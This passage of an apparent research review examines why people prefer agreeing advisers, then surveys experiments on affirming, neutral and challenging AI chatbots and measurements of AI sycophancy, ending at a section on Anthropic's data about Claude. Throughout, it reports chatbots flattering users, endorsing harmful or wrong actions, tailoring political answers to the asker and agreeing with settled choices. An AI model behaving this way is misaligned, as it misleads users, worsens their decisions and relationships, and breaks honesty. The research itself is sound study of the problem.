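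In three experiments, students rated and ranked their interest in texts for and against abortion and, in one experiment, euthanasia as well. Albarracín and Mitchell calculated the correlation between students' attitudes and their preference for texts on one side. A high correlation means that students mostly wanted to read what they agreed with.

| Experiment | Students | High defensive confidence | Low defensive confidence |
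|---|---|---|---|
| Measured, abortion | 40 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Measured, euthanasia | 40 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| Induced by a writing task, abortion | 75 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Measured earlier in the semester, abortion | 193 | 0.30 | 0.54 |

The pattern is the same every time, though it is weakest in the largest sample. The two rows for the first experiment come from the same 40 students.

In the writing task, students described a time when they had felt sure that they were right and that nothing could change their mind, or a time when they had felt doubtful and easily swayed. Those who recalled feeling sure then showed less preference for agreement, which suggests that confidence reduces this preference. But the instructions combined feeling right with feeling hard to persuade, so the experiment doesn't show which feeling mattered.

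Another weakness is that students in the first two experiments reported their attitudes only after choosing texts. Some may have adjusted their answers to match the texts they had just chosen. If less confident people did this more, it would exaggerate the difference.

In the experiment with 193 students, Albarracín and Mitchell also asked what the students expected from each text. Students generally expected to argue more effectively against the opposing text than against the one on their own side, and to feel surer of their view after reading the latter. Both gaps were wider among less confident students and largely accounted for the difference in what students chose to read, but expecting to feel good about oneself did not explain it. The first gap is hard to reconcile with the theory, because people who doubt they can answer the other side should expect less success in arguing against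 it.

### From listening to changing one's mind

Confident people may be easier to persuade as a result. Each of the 193 students read one of the two texts and then reported their attitude to abortion again. The correlation between their attitudes before and after reading was 0.70 among students low in defensive confidence and 0.37 among those high in it. Earlier attitudes explained about half of the variation in later ones for the less confident group, and about 14% for the confident group.

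A low correlation shows that people's attitudes changed, but not in which direction. Some people could have read a text on their own side and become more extreme. Two further results suggest that opposing texts played a part. The students leaned against abortion on average, and the confident ones ended up more favorable to it than the others, after controlling for initial attitudes. The link between confidence and attitude change also weakened when Albarracín and Mitchell controlled for which text people had read, although their test of this just missed the usual level of significance (p = 0.055).

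Both texts in the experiment contained strong arguments. Weak arguments can leave people unmoved or even push them further from the position being argued, so defensive confidence won't always lead to a change of mind. It makes people more willing to listen to an adviser who corrects them, but the adviser still needs good arguments to persuade them.

Confidence may also lead people to listen to the wrong critics. In an experiment by Lowin (1969), participants preferred material that agreed with them when all of it came from experts (0.52 if they were confident and 0.64 if they were not). When it all came from novices, they preferred material from the opposing side, especially if they were confident (−0.50 against −0.18). They may have been looking for arguments that were easy to refute, or avoiding embarrassingly weak support for their own view. A principal who is proud of listening to her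 critics might similarly choose critics whose arguments she can easily refute.

*Do Confident People Behave Differently?* (Albarracín, Wang and Albarracín, 2012) applies the idea to politics, including voters who defect from their own party, and contrasts it with the common assumption that confident people are the least likely to change. If the paper is right, a colleague who enjoys arguments may be easier to persuade than one who avoids them.

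### Confidence in being right

Brechan (2002) found larger biases among people who were confident in their attitude, which is the opposite of what this theory seems to predict. In one study, d was 1.72 among confident people and 1.07 among those who were not confident. In another, it was 1.79 and 0.99. These are some of the largest biases in the meta-analysis.

Most other experiments point toward less bias among confident people, or no difference. Thayer (1969) gave participants false feedback about their ability and found a d of 0.07 for those who had good reason to feel confident and 0.36 for the rest. In an experiment by Micucci (1972), feedback that lowered people's self-esteem produced a strong preference for agreement (1.04), but people with high or moderate self-esteem slightly preferred disagreement (about −0.3). Apart from Brechan's result, the main exception is Freedman's null result.

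The difference may come from how researchers created or measured confidence. Brechan asked people how confident they were in a view they already held, on an issue involving their values. People who are very sure of such a view usually also care a great deal about it, and commitment strengthens the bias. False feedback can raise someone's confidence without making her care more about the issue. Hart and colleagues recognise the problem, and their prediction that confidence reduces the bias applies only when commitment stays the same.

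It also matters what a person is confident about. Someone who is sure she could answer any objection has no reason to fear an adviser who would correct her, but if she is sure she is right, she may see no reason to pay for one. This would explain why defensive confidence made individual students more open, while disagreement made groups search more evenly by making them less certain. To test this explanation, researchers would have to measure both kinds of confidence, along with commitment, in the same people.

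### Expecting disagreement to be unpleasant

People may also avoid opposing views because they expect to dislike hearing them. Participants questioned by Frimer and colleagues expected that listening to the other side would take effort, frustrate them, and could damage their relationship with the speaker. If the experience is less unpleasant than people expect, correcting that mistake should make them more willing to listen.

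In *Selective exposure partly relies on faulty affective forecasts*, Dorison, Minson and Rogers (2019) tested whether people avoid opposing views partly because they overestimate how bad those views will make them feel. They ran five studies with about 2,450 participants. People who had voted for Hillary Clinton expected to feel worse while watching Donald Trump's inaugural address than they did. Republicans and Democrats made the same mistake about speeches by senators from the other party. One reason was that people underestimated how much of the content they would agree with. When the researchers corrected these expectations, selective exposure fell by about a third.

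This result is promising because the intervention requires only a little information and no change in anyone's values or incentives. But hearing a senator's speech is different from hearing criticism of one's own plan, and a principal may be right that the correcting adviser's memo will be unpleasant to read. A trial period with such an adviser might still help if the memos turn out to be milder than she feared, or to contain more that she agrees with.

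Even accurate expectations about how an article will make people feel would not completely remove the preference for agreement. Hillman (2024), in *Miserable But Validated*, had people choose between pairs of news articles in which the supportive article was negative in tone and the challenging one was positive. People tended to choose the article that supported their beliefs, although they expected it to put them in a worse mood, so avoiding unpleasantness can't be the only motive.

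Participants may have wanted to feel that others were on their side. Hillman found a stronger preference for validating articles among people who had learned that most others disagreed with them, and among people whom the other players had left out of a computer ball game. The meta-analysis had found no such increase after a challenge, so feeling alone with a view may matter more than hearing arguments against it. If so, a principal is most likely to want an affirming adviser when her colleagues have just turned against her plan, which is also when she has the most reason to think something is wrong with it.

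## Experiments with affirming and challenging AI advisers

An AI system can support a person at any hour, even when all her colleagues have turned against her plan. A few lines of instructions can also make the same model affirming, neutral or critical, so researchers can offer people advisers that differ little except in how they respond to their users' views.

### Choosing between three versions of one model

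The most direct test is the last of five studies by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. In it, 500 American adults each described a personal situation they wanted advice on and discussed it with three chatbots, called Model A, Model B and Model C. One affirmed the participant's views and reasoning, one offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and one questioned the participant's views and gave counterarguments. After three exchanges with each chatbot, participants picked the one they would most want to continue talking to.

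A small majority, 273 people (54.6%), picked the affirming chatbot. The test statistic that Ibrahim and colleagues report implies that one of the other two was picked by 125 people and the other by 102, but not which was which. The affirming chatbot was therefore between 2.2 and 2.7 times as popular as the challenging one. This corresponds to a d of between 0.43 and 0.54, somewhat above the average of 0.36 for articles and speeches. The comparison is rough, because we don't know how people would have chosen between the affirming and challenging chatbots if there had been no neutral one.

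People who picked the affirming chatbot were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but not reliably more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that its advice was the most objective. So most people who wanted the affirming chatbot don't seem to have mistaken its agreement for better advice. They liked being understood, which is closer to what Gentzkow and colleagues call psychological utility than to using agreement as a sign of accuracy.

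This preference may be sensible for a personal dilemma. Someone deciding whether to confront her sister may want sympathy as much as advice, and often there is no right answer. After three exchanges, participants could judge a chatbot's manner but not whether its advice worked. People may also want to keep talking to an adviser they wouldn't rely on for a decision. The participants came from Prolific, which pays people to take part in online studies, and they had nothing to gain by picking the better adviser.

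The challenging chatbot also differed somewhat from a correcting adviser, which objects only when the principal is wrong. All three chatbots ran on a November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. To make one of them challenging, the researchers inserted a hidden exchange in which the user asked it to point out flaws and contradictions, and this instruction applied whether or not the participant's reasoning was sound. Many people who would tire of constant objections might still accept occasional ones. The experiment shows that more people want affirmation than challenge in such conversations, but it can't show how many would turn down an adviser that objected only when they were wrong.

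### Three weeks with an affirming chatbot

People do not seem to look for affirmation from AI systems in particular. In their first study, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people how important various kinds of support would be from an AI system or from someone close to them. People considered emotional support (d = 0.77) and recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64) much more important from someone close. The source made no difference to how important they considered practical information.

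When 391 other people discussed a situation with either an affirming or a neutral chatbot, the affirming one scored higher on emotional support (d = 0.54) and recognition (d = 0.73), but not reliably higher on information (d = 0.07). So it did best at the kinds of support that people had considered less important in an AI system. This resembles the research on singing coaches, in which people expected to choose a coach for expertise but then chose one for enthusiasm. But different people took part in each of these studies, so they don't show that anyone acted against their own stated preferences.

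The three-week study is more informative about lasting effects. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot were to have 12 conversations of at least seven turns. The conversations were about possibly unwise things they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Support could therefore be harmful, but the researchers didn't measure whether participants' decisions turned out badly.

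People normally preferred to take such matters to friends and family. This preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the affirming chatbot than with the neutral one (d = 0.19), and by the end people were nearly as inclined to consult the affirming chatbot as they were to consult friends and family. The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks. Feeling understood by the chatbot statistically accounted for more than half of the difference, but feeling more certain did not explain it. People also felt slightly more understood over time, so the appeal of affirmation did not fade with familiarity.

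Participants with the affirming chatbot were also a little less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent about as much time with other people. In another of the studies, 592 people discussed a situation with a chatbot and then thought about raising it with someone they would normally consult. After an affirming conversation, they felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (d = 0.26). They also expected that making the other person understand would take more effort (d = 0.18).

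These effects are small, but they suggest how a principal could lose an adviser who would correct her without ever rejecting him. If she feels she has already discussed her plan thoroughly, she may not take it to the colleague who would have objected. A test of which adviser she prefers would not detect this, because she never compares the two.

### How researchers measure sycophancy

To measure sycophancy, researchers need a standard for how much agreement or praise is warranted. They can use the correct answer for factual questions and ask about both sides for questions of opinion. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), by Batista and Griffiths, gives the example of asking a chatbot whether films are getting longer, and then whether they are getting shorter. The user is likely to get an affirming reply both times, and at least one must be wrong.

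Sycophancy is harder to recognize in personal advice, because a chatbot can approve of a person while contradicting what she says. If someone writes that she thinks she did something wrong, the reply "You did what is right for you" disagrees with her statement but tells her what she probably hopes to hear. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, call this social sycophancy. They compared how often models and people explicitly endorse what a user has done or plans to do.

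They tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* puts this as a model being 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm a user's view. But the number seems to be a difference in percentage points, averaged over three sets of material:

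| Material | Number | Endorsement by people | Endorsement by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | About 48 points higher |
| Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful or dishonest acts | 6,560 | Not given | 47% |

The average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49. A ratio can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, because Cheng and colleagues selected only posts by people the community had condemned. If this reading is right, models endorsed the user's action in about 87% of the general requests, and the gap is considerably larger than the usual wording suggests.

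However, the rates leave out every response that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved. For the median model, only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice counted. The 87% is therefore the share of approvals among clear verdicts, and a user would hear explicit approval much less often. She might still take a neutral reply as approval. A 2025 preprint with the same title points out that if someone explains her thinking and asks what to do next, a reply that only offers suggestions implies that her thinking was sound.

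Both measures also depend on whom researchers use for comparison. Reddit users judging a stranger may be harsher than a friend would be, although Cheng and colleagues found similar results with other judges. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing a model's answers only with each other. The study used 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI assistants, in which users asked identical questions and differed only in a randomly assigned political identity. The topics ranged from abortion and Catalan independence to pineapple on pizza. The assistants' political leanings depended on who was asking, and some varied their answers more for users on one side than for those on the other.

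This method shows that an assistant adapts to its user, but not which of its answers is right. It also shows a problem with choosing an AI adviser on someone else's recommendation. A colleague with different politics may have found an assistant pleasantly critical, while the principal may find the same assistant agreeable.

### Advice about conflicts with other people

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test how affirmation affects the person receiving it. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from Reddit, where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. They then rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship,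 such as by apologizing. The table gives the difference an affirming reply made to these ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Participants | Conviction of being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

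The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts. They knew much more about these and had presumably already formed an opinion, which would be harder for a chatbot to change. But the replies still affected people's letters to the other person, in which 75% apologized or admitted fault after disapproving replies, compared with 50% after affirming ones.

Participants rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the affirming model's ability and integrity slightly more, and were about 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. Many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". These ratings suggest that people would choose the affirming model, but each participant received only one kind of reply. In the live conversations, willingness to return differed by about 0.6 points, and it is hard to know how large a majority that difference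 would produce if people could choose between the two models.

Trust also seems to work differently here than in Ibrahim and colleagues' study, where people chose between three chatbots and did not think the affirming one gave more useful advice. Perhaps people need something to compare affirmation with before they notice that it is merely pleasant. If so, letting a principal try several advisers side by side might help her judge their advice more accurately, even if she still picks the pleasant one.

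The main weakness of these experiments is that they compared the affirming chatbot only with one that disapproved of what people had done. The differences could come from affirmation making people more stubborn, disapproval making them more contrite, or both. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral condition because participants often read neutral replies as mild approval.

Other results suggest that disapproval accounts for a good part of the effect. In an additional experiment on conflicts, Ibrahim and colleagues compared affirming and neutral chatbots with 1,099 participants. A single affirming conversation did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. In the three-week study, people with the affirming chatbot felt more certain than those with the challenging one, but not reliably more certain than those with the neutral one. Disagreement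 from a chatbot can therefore move people, but a principal may gain little by replacing an affirming adviser with a neutral one.

### Political conversations

People also prefer chatbots that agree with them on political topics. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people consistently preferred and chose sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 people discussed gun control with GPT-4o, which was told to validate their view, told to question it, or given no instructions about it. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare with a newer model, GPT-5,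 and the third added models from two other companies.

Brief conversations with the validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with the questioning chatbot made them less so. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that the models without special instructions had no effect on attitudes. The results therefore show what a deliberately sycophantic chatbot could do, but are weaker evidence about ordinary ones.

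People considered the validating chatbot unbiased and the questioning one highly biased. They were right about the questioning chatbot but wrong about the validating one, because both had instructions to respond to the participant's view in a fixed way. This could be a serious obstacle for an adviser who corrects his principal. Even if she sincerely wants an unbiased adviser, she may reject him as biased and hire a flatterer who seems balanced, believing that she chose on the merits. The reputation explanation accounts for part of this, but it does not justify treating agreement as evidence of neutrality.

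The third experiment separated two things that sycophantic chatbots usually do together. Some chatbots presented facts that supported the participant's side, while others validated the participant without giving facts. Attitudes became more extreme and certain mainly because of the one-sided facts, while participants' enjoyment came mainly from the validation.

This result suggests that an adviser could keep much of what people like about affirmation, and avoid much of its harm, by acknowledging why the principal holds her view and then telling her the facts against it. Rathje and colleagues did not test this combination, since their validating chatbots gave either supportive facts or none. The result also doesn't show whether people would still feel validated after hearing the unwelcome facts.

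In the experiment reported in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people talked with a political chatbot and then said whether it had mostly agreed or disagreed with them. Most answered correctly, but they were worse at recognizing disagreement than agreement, especially from a chatbot on their own side. One explanation is that the chatbots disagreed so respectfully that some participants did not notice. People may therefore be more willing to choose an adviser that corrects them politely, but also more likely to miss that it disagrees with them.

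### Choosing a fact-checker by its politics

People can also choose an AI adviser by its politics before talking to it. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) let 293 Americans choose which of two chatbots would check eight news headlines for them. Participants saw a few of the news outlets each chatbot relied on, such as The Guardian and Mother Jones for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning chatbot, and among conservatives, 64.2% chose the right-leaning one.

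Liberals chose the chatbot on their own side more often than conservatives did, but 75.4% of moderates also chose the left-leaning one. Compared with moderates, conservatives shifted about 40 points toward their own side and liberals only about 13, although liberals had less room to shift. Moderates may have trusted the left-leaning chatbot's sources more. That chatbot was also slightly more accurate, labeling 88% to 91% of true headlines correctly, against 80% to 86% for the other. The two were closer on false headlines. So most liberals chose the better fact-checker, whether they were looking for accuracy or agreement. Conservatives who chose the right-leaning chatbot lost a few points of accuracy, but they had no way of knowing this.

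In a separate experiment, He and colleagues gave 412 people both chatbots in turn. A correct verdict moved their trust in a headline in the right direction by a little under one point on a five-point scale. How politically distant people felt from the chatbot made no difference when it correctly labeled a headline false. When it confirmed a true headline that favored the other side, trust rose slightly less among people who saw the chatbot as politically distant.

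People who would probably not have chosen an opposing chatbot were thus willing to learn from one. This suggests that a principal may find it harder to choose an opposing adviser than to believe one. But participants followed the chatbots too readily. When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about a point, as much as it rose after a correct verdict. People who accept an AI system's corrections will also accept its mistakes, so an adviser that corrects people has to be right far more often than it is wrong.

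The wider evidence is mixed on whether people resist disagreement from chatbots. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda on chatbots with several personas, cites a finding that people resist opposing views less from a chatbot than from a human, because they see chatbots as less biased and less intent on persuading them. The participants who called the questioning chatbot highly biased show that this advantage has limits. A fact-checker that names its sources may seem less hostile than a chatbot that questions a person's opinion on abortion. The agenda also describes the effects of offering different personas as understudied.

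### An agreeable model that still improved decisions

The most important evidence against the pessimistic reading comes from an experiment with many kinds of decision. Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 Americans and gave each person ten decisions from a set of thirty. Some had a correct answer, such as estimating a tax bill, and others did not, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Most involved real money. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without help or after about three minutes with a chatbot. The default opening message to the chatbot included their leaning.

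The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. About 62% of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning, and it agreed more than it disagreed in all thirty tasks. Of the 249 researchers who made predictions, 82% expected an affirming adviser of this kind to push people further in the direction they already favored.

The conversations brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Without a chatbot, their decisions differed by about 1.03 standard deviations, and the ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. In tasks with a correct answer, people's errors also shrank by 0.12 standard deviations. The second finding matters more, because moving away from a first inclination doesn't always improve a decision.

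Conlon and Schwardmann favor the explanation that an agreeable adviser can still mention things a person had overlooked. Someone who leans toward a risky investment has probably already thought of the arguments for it, so if the chatbot raises three arguments in favor and two against, the two against may be the only new ones. A ratio of 1.6 to 1 is also slightly more balanced than the 1.92 to 1 at which people choose articles for themselves, so some people may hear more opposition from a sycophantic chatbot than they would have looked for. The comparison is only approximate because it sets arguments in a conversation against titles on a list.

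Sycophancy still made the chatbot less helpful. For another set of decisions, the chatbot was also instructed to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning. The share of its arguments that supported their leaning rose to 77%, and it no longer brought people's decisions reliably closer together (a change of −0.03). It reduced errors by less than the ordinary chatbot did, although this difference was not always statistically reliable. It also made people more certain that they had decided well. A principal who judges advisers by how confident she feels afterwards would therefore rate the less helpful one more highly.

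Across tasks, the balance of arguments predicted the effect on decisions better than agreement did, and flattery was the weakest predictor. This fits Rathje and colleagues' finding that one-sided facts change attitudes more than validation does, although one experiment was about politics and the other mostly about money.

People also did not ask for more sycophancy. After each conversation, they could request either the same chatbot or a different one for a later task, with a 1% chance that the researchers would act on one of their choices. About 65% asked for the same one, and the extra sycophancy lowered this by 1.5 percentage points. People also found the more sycophantic conversations slightly less useful and enjoyable. Using GPT-5.2 instead of the less advanced GPT-4o raised requests for the same chatbot by about 5 percentage points, so the quality of the model affected people's choices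 more than how much it agreed with them.

These results are compatible with the majority choosing the affirming chatbot out of three, because Conlon and Schwardmann compared an agreeable chatbot only with a more agreeable one, never with a neutral or critical one. People may prefer a moderate amount of agreement to either more or less. Their preference probably also depends on what they want help with. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had a decision to get right and often earned money by doing so, whereas the people who wanted advice on their personal lives mostly valued being understood. When participants could say which tasks they wanted a chatbot for, they chose it more often for complex tasks and those with a correct answer, and less often for moral ones.

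A sycophantic chatbot can do harm even when there is a correct answer. In a classic task by the psychologist Peter Wason, people try to discover a hidden rule about numbers, and usually fail because they test only examples that fit their first guess. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, Batista and Griffiths found that AI use may heighten this bias. A person doing this task needs a counterexample above all, and more support for her guess adds almost nothing. A principal whose plan rests on one mistaken assumption is in much the same position.

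Two other features of the experiment call for caution. Participants earned a bonus if their conversations were among the most engaged, so they may have paid more attention to the chatbot's arguments than most users do. Few people have much pride at stake in a tax estimate, and Conlon and Schwardmann expect that sycophancy could do more damage when a decision touches on someone's identity or ego. But the ordinary chatbot in the experiment was more sycophantic than about two thirds of the 54 other models to which they sent the same opening messages. All of those models raised more supporting than opposing arguments, and there was no clear increase in sycophancy among models released since 2024.

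### Labels, warnings and assigned advisers

If people choose affirming advisers partly because they don't recognize them as affirming, labeling them might help. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested this with 2,610 people. Participants saw either no label or one of three: that they were talking to an AI system, that it was sycophantic, or that it was sycophantic and could affect their relationships and well-being. The labels changed how people perceived the sycophantic AI and reduced their dependence on it, but did not make them less susceptible to its influence.

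A warning could therefore be more useful before a principal picks an adviser than after. A warning that makes her less inclined to rely on a sycophantic system may lead her to look for another one, but it will not protect her if she keeps using the same system. The experiment did not offer a correcting adviser as an alternative, so it can't show whether people who lost interest in one system would have moved to a better one.

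In the second experiment on conflicts, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI. Participants who thought it came from an AI trusted it less and were less willing to return, but affirming replies had the same effect on their judgment either way.

Some people notice sycophancy without a label. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyzed users' discussions of ChatGPT. Some users complained that its praise had become meaningless because it would validate any position. Others valued the support, and some of them compared it to methods in psychotherapy. Only about 1.3% of the discussions mentioned a loss of trust. People who post about a chatbot aren't typical users, but their reactions suggest that people who recognize flattery don't always want a different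 adviser.

Feedback on who was right had a much larger effect on people's choices in Jaquiery and Yeung's experiments. The people who chose between Ibrahim and colleagues' three chatbots got no feedback of this kind, because they chose before acting on any of the advice. A comparable test with AI systems would let people see how their decisions turned out over several weeks before they chose again. It would work best for decisions such as forecasts or budgets, where people can find out fairly soon who was right.

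Another possibility is to assign people a correcting adviser, as He and colleagues did with their opposing fact-checkers. But people may resent an AI adviser they did not choose. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences even when it is not* (2026), people who asked for an AI and got one felt more empathy and satisfaction than people who had an AI imposed on them. Among people who talked to a human, it made no significant difference whether they had asked for one. The study was about comfort rather than correction, but some leaders would probably dislike a critical AI system at first if their organization assigned it to them. That dislike may not last, since, according to the paper's title, even an unchosen AI can shift people's preferences.

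## How people steer search engines and AI systems toward agreement

An organization can assign a leader a critical AI adviser, but it can't easily control how she uses it. She can still get agreeable advice from it by how she words her questions, by setting it to a friendlier style, or by arguing with an answer until it changes. She can also take the question to another system. None of this feels like choosing an adviser, so she may do it without noticing.

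### Search terms that lean one way

Search engines return whatever best matches the words a person types, so a one-sided search tends to bring one-sided results. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) examined this in 21 studies with 9,906 people. They first asked 768 people what they believed about six topics and what they would type into Google to learn more. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated which way each search term leaned. In later studies, they randomly assigned other people to search one of two opposite terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", then measured their beliefs. In the table, d is the difference in belief between the two assigned groups.

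| Topic | People's own terms that leaned one way | Correlation of own term with prior belief | Effect of assigned term (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health effects of caffeine | 25% | 0.13 | 1.08 |
| Future gas prices | 16% | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Future crime rates | 9% | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Nuclear energy | 17% | 0.19 | 1.39 |
| Economic impact of coronavirus | 34% | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Societal impact of bitcoin | 13% | 0.21 | 0.69 |

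Most people's own search terms were neutral, and the direction of a term was only weakly related to what the person believed. The link was stronger (0.34) when 713 other people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. To check that the search results, not the wording of the term, changed people's minds, Leung and Urminsky showed 251 people identical results under three different caffeine terms. People's beliefs did not differ by term.

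The large effects in the last column come from assigning everyone a one-sided search term, so they overstate the effect of ordinary searching. An experiment with 751 people gives a better estimate. They searched for the health effects of caffeine, using either their own term or "caffeine health benefits and risks". Prior beliefs predicted later ones with a slope of 0.64 among people who used their own term and 0.55 among those given the other one. The direction of the search term accounted for only 0.045 of the 0.64, or about 7%. The wording of a search therefore helps beliefs persist, but most of their persistence has other causes.

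The effect can still influence people's decisions. Among 346 Dutch students, 52% of those assigned to search for the benefits of caffeine chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home, compared with 36% of those assigned to search for its risks.

Chatbots can have the same effect. In a study of 774 people, each read ChatGPT's answer to one of two opposite queries. The two groups' beliefs about gas prices, crime and nuclear energy then differed by about half a standard deviation, although the answers acknowledged the other side. The model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old. A version of Microsoft's Bing that used the newer GPT-4 changed the query "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons" before searching, but it did not make such changes consistently. Leung and Urminsky found the effect again when people used it to look up caffeine.

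### Positive testing

In the studies that asked, only 5% to 11% of people said they were looking for confirmation, and the results held when these people were excluded. People may not know or admit why they chose a search term, but positive testing could also explain their choices without any defensive motive. Positive testing is the habit of asking questions to which a yes would confirm one's guess. For example, someone who wonders whether coffee is bad for her may type "coffee health risks".

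A leading question does little harm if the answer can still be no, but it becomes a problem when the source tends to agree. A search for health risks brings up pages about health risks, and an agreeable AI system may support whatever the user suggests.

Positive testing can be sensible. Suppose an AI system can identify the better of A and B in 60% of cases and otherwise answers yes to any question. It then behaves like the pro-A adviser in the earlier example if the principal asks "Is A better?" and like the pro-B adviser if she asks "Is B better?" When she is 70% sure of A, the first question leads her to the right choice 88% of the time and the second only 72%. So she should ask about the option she already favors, provided that the system answers no when it identifies the other option as better. If she can ask for a full comparison of A and B, she has much less reason to ask a yes-or-no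 question.

If biased searches come mostly from positive testing, people should be willing to accept a broader answer than they asked for. Leung and Urminsky had 793 people ask a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. Half of the chatbots had instructions to give the most relevant answer, and half to give a balanced one. People who received balanced answers afterward had more positive beliefs about aging (3.98 versus 3.40), and they found the answers just as useful and relevant. The result does not show that their beliefs became more accurate.

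Asking people to correct for their own wording was less effective. In one experiment, people assigned opposite search terms differed by 1.67 points in their beliefs about caffeine, but by only 0.87 points when they first considered what they might have concluded from the opposite term. Having people search a second time did not reduce the influence of their earlier beliefs, though that study had only 130 participants. In a survey of 101 people, 84% said they would be interested in a "Search Broadly" button, but the research on singing coaches is a reason to doubt that they would press it.

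These results are fairly encouraging for an adviser who corrects people by default. But few people have much at stake in the health effects of caffeine, and Leung and Urminsky expect broader answers to have less effect where people hold strong views.

### Questions, statements and settled choices

People often tell an AI system what they think instead of asking a question, as Gordon and Schweitzer's participants did with human advisers. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested what difference this makes in *Ask Don't Tell*. They started with 40 questions with no settled answer, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and rewrote each as ten statements for or against the same claim. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to every version ten times, and two AI models graded the replies from 0 to 15 for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults.

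Questions drew almost no sycophancy. Plain statements drew more, statements beginning "I believe" drew still more, and those beginning "I am convinced" drew the most. Part of the gap between questions and statements exists almost by definition, because a bare question contains no view to agree with, so the differences among the statements are more informative. Most replies were only mildly sycophantic, with a median score of 1.

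Dubois and colleagues also compared ways of reducing sycophancy. Their estimates imply that telling the model not to be sycophantic cut the odds of a higher sycophancy score by a factor of about 1.9. Having the model first restate the user's claim as a question cut them by a factor of about 2.6. Having a separate model write the question, so that the answering model never saw the user's words, cut them the most, by a factor of about 5.4. A manager can do something similar by asking how long a project will take without mentioning that she expects six weeks.

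Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models, including the recent GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 20 everyday choices such as naming a cat Luna or Willow, allowing only yes or no answers. In five of six model families, older releases tended to agree more when the user sought confirmation ("Luna is the better choice, right?") than when she asked neutrally. Newer releases tended to do the opposite.

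The same newer models still agreed more often when the user stated her choice. If she wrote "I've settled on Luna" before asking whether it was better, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. One version of GPT-5.6 agreed 28 points less often than normal after "right?" and 48 points more often after "I've settled on". Parikh concludes that these models respond to the form of the request, since both wordings make it equally clear what the user wants to hear. A principal who tests an assistant by adding "right?" to a question could therefore overestimate its independence.

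Replacing "right?" with "maybe?", which makes the user sound less sure, raised agreement by 27 points. This seems to conflict with Dubois and colleagues, who found more sycophancy toward more certain users. Part of the explanation is that "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" can mean merely that Luna might be better, and a model could agree with that whichever name the user gave. The two studies agree on prompts that present the choice as settled, which are the closest match to Dubois and colleagues' statements of conviction.

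The choices Parikh used had no correct answers, and his method can't distinguish a "no" from a refusal to judge. Agreeing with a settled choice is also partly reasonable in matters of taste, because an owner who has settled on the name Luna for a cat probably likes it more than the alternatives. That reason would not justify agreeing with a principal who has settled on a sales forecast.

### Arguing with the answer

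A user who dislikes the first answer can object to it. The best data on how often people do this come from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which analyzed conversations with the company's own chatbot, Claude. From a million conversations in March and April 2026, Anthropic identified about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their personal lives. An automated grader, itself a Claude model, judged that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality.

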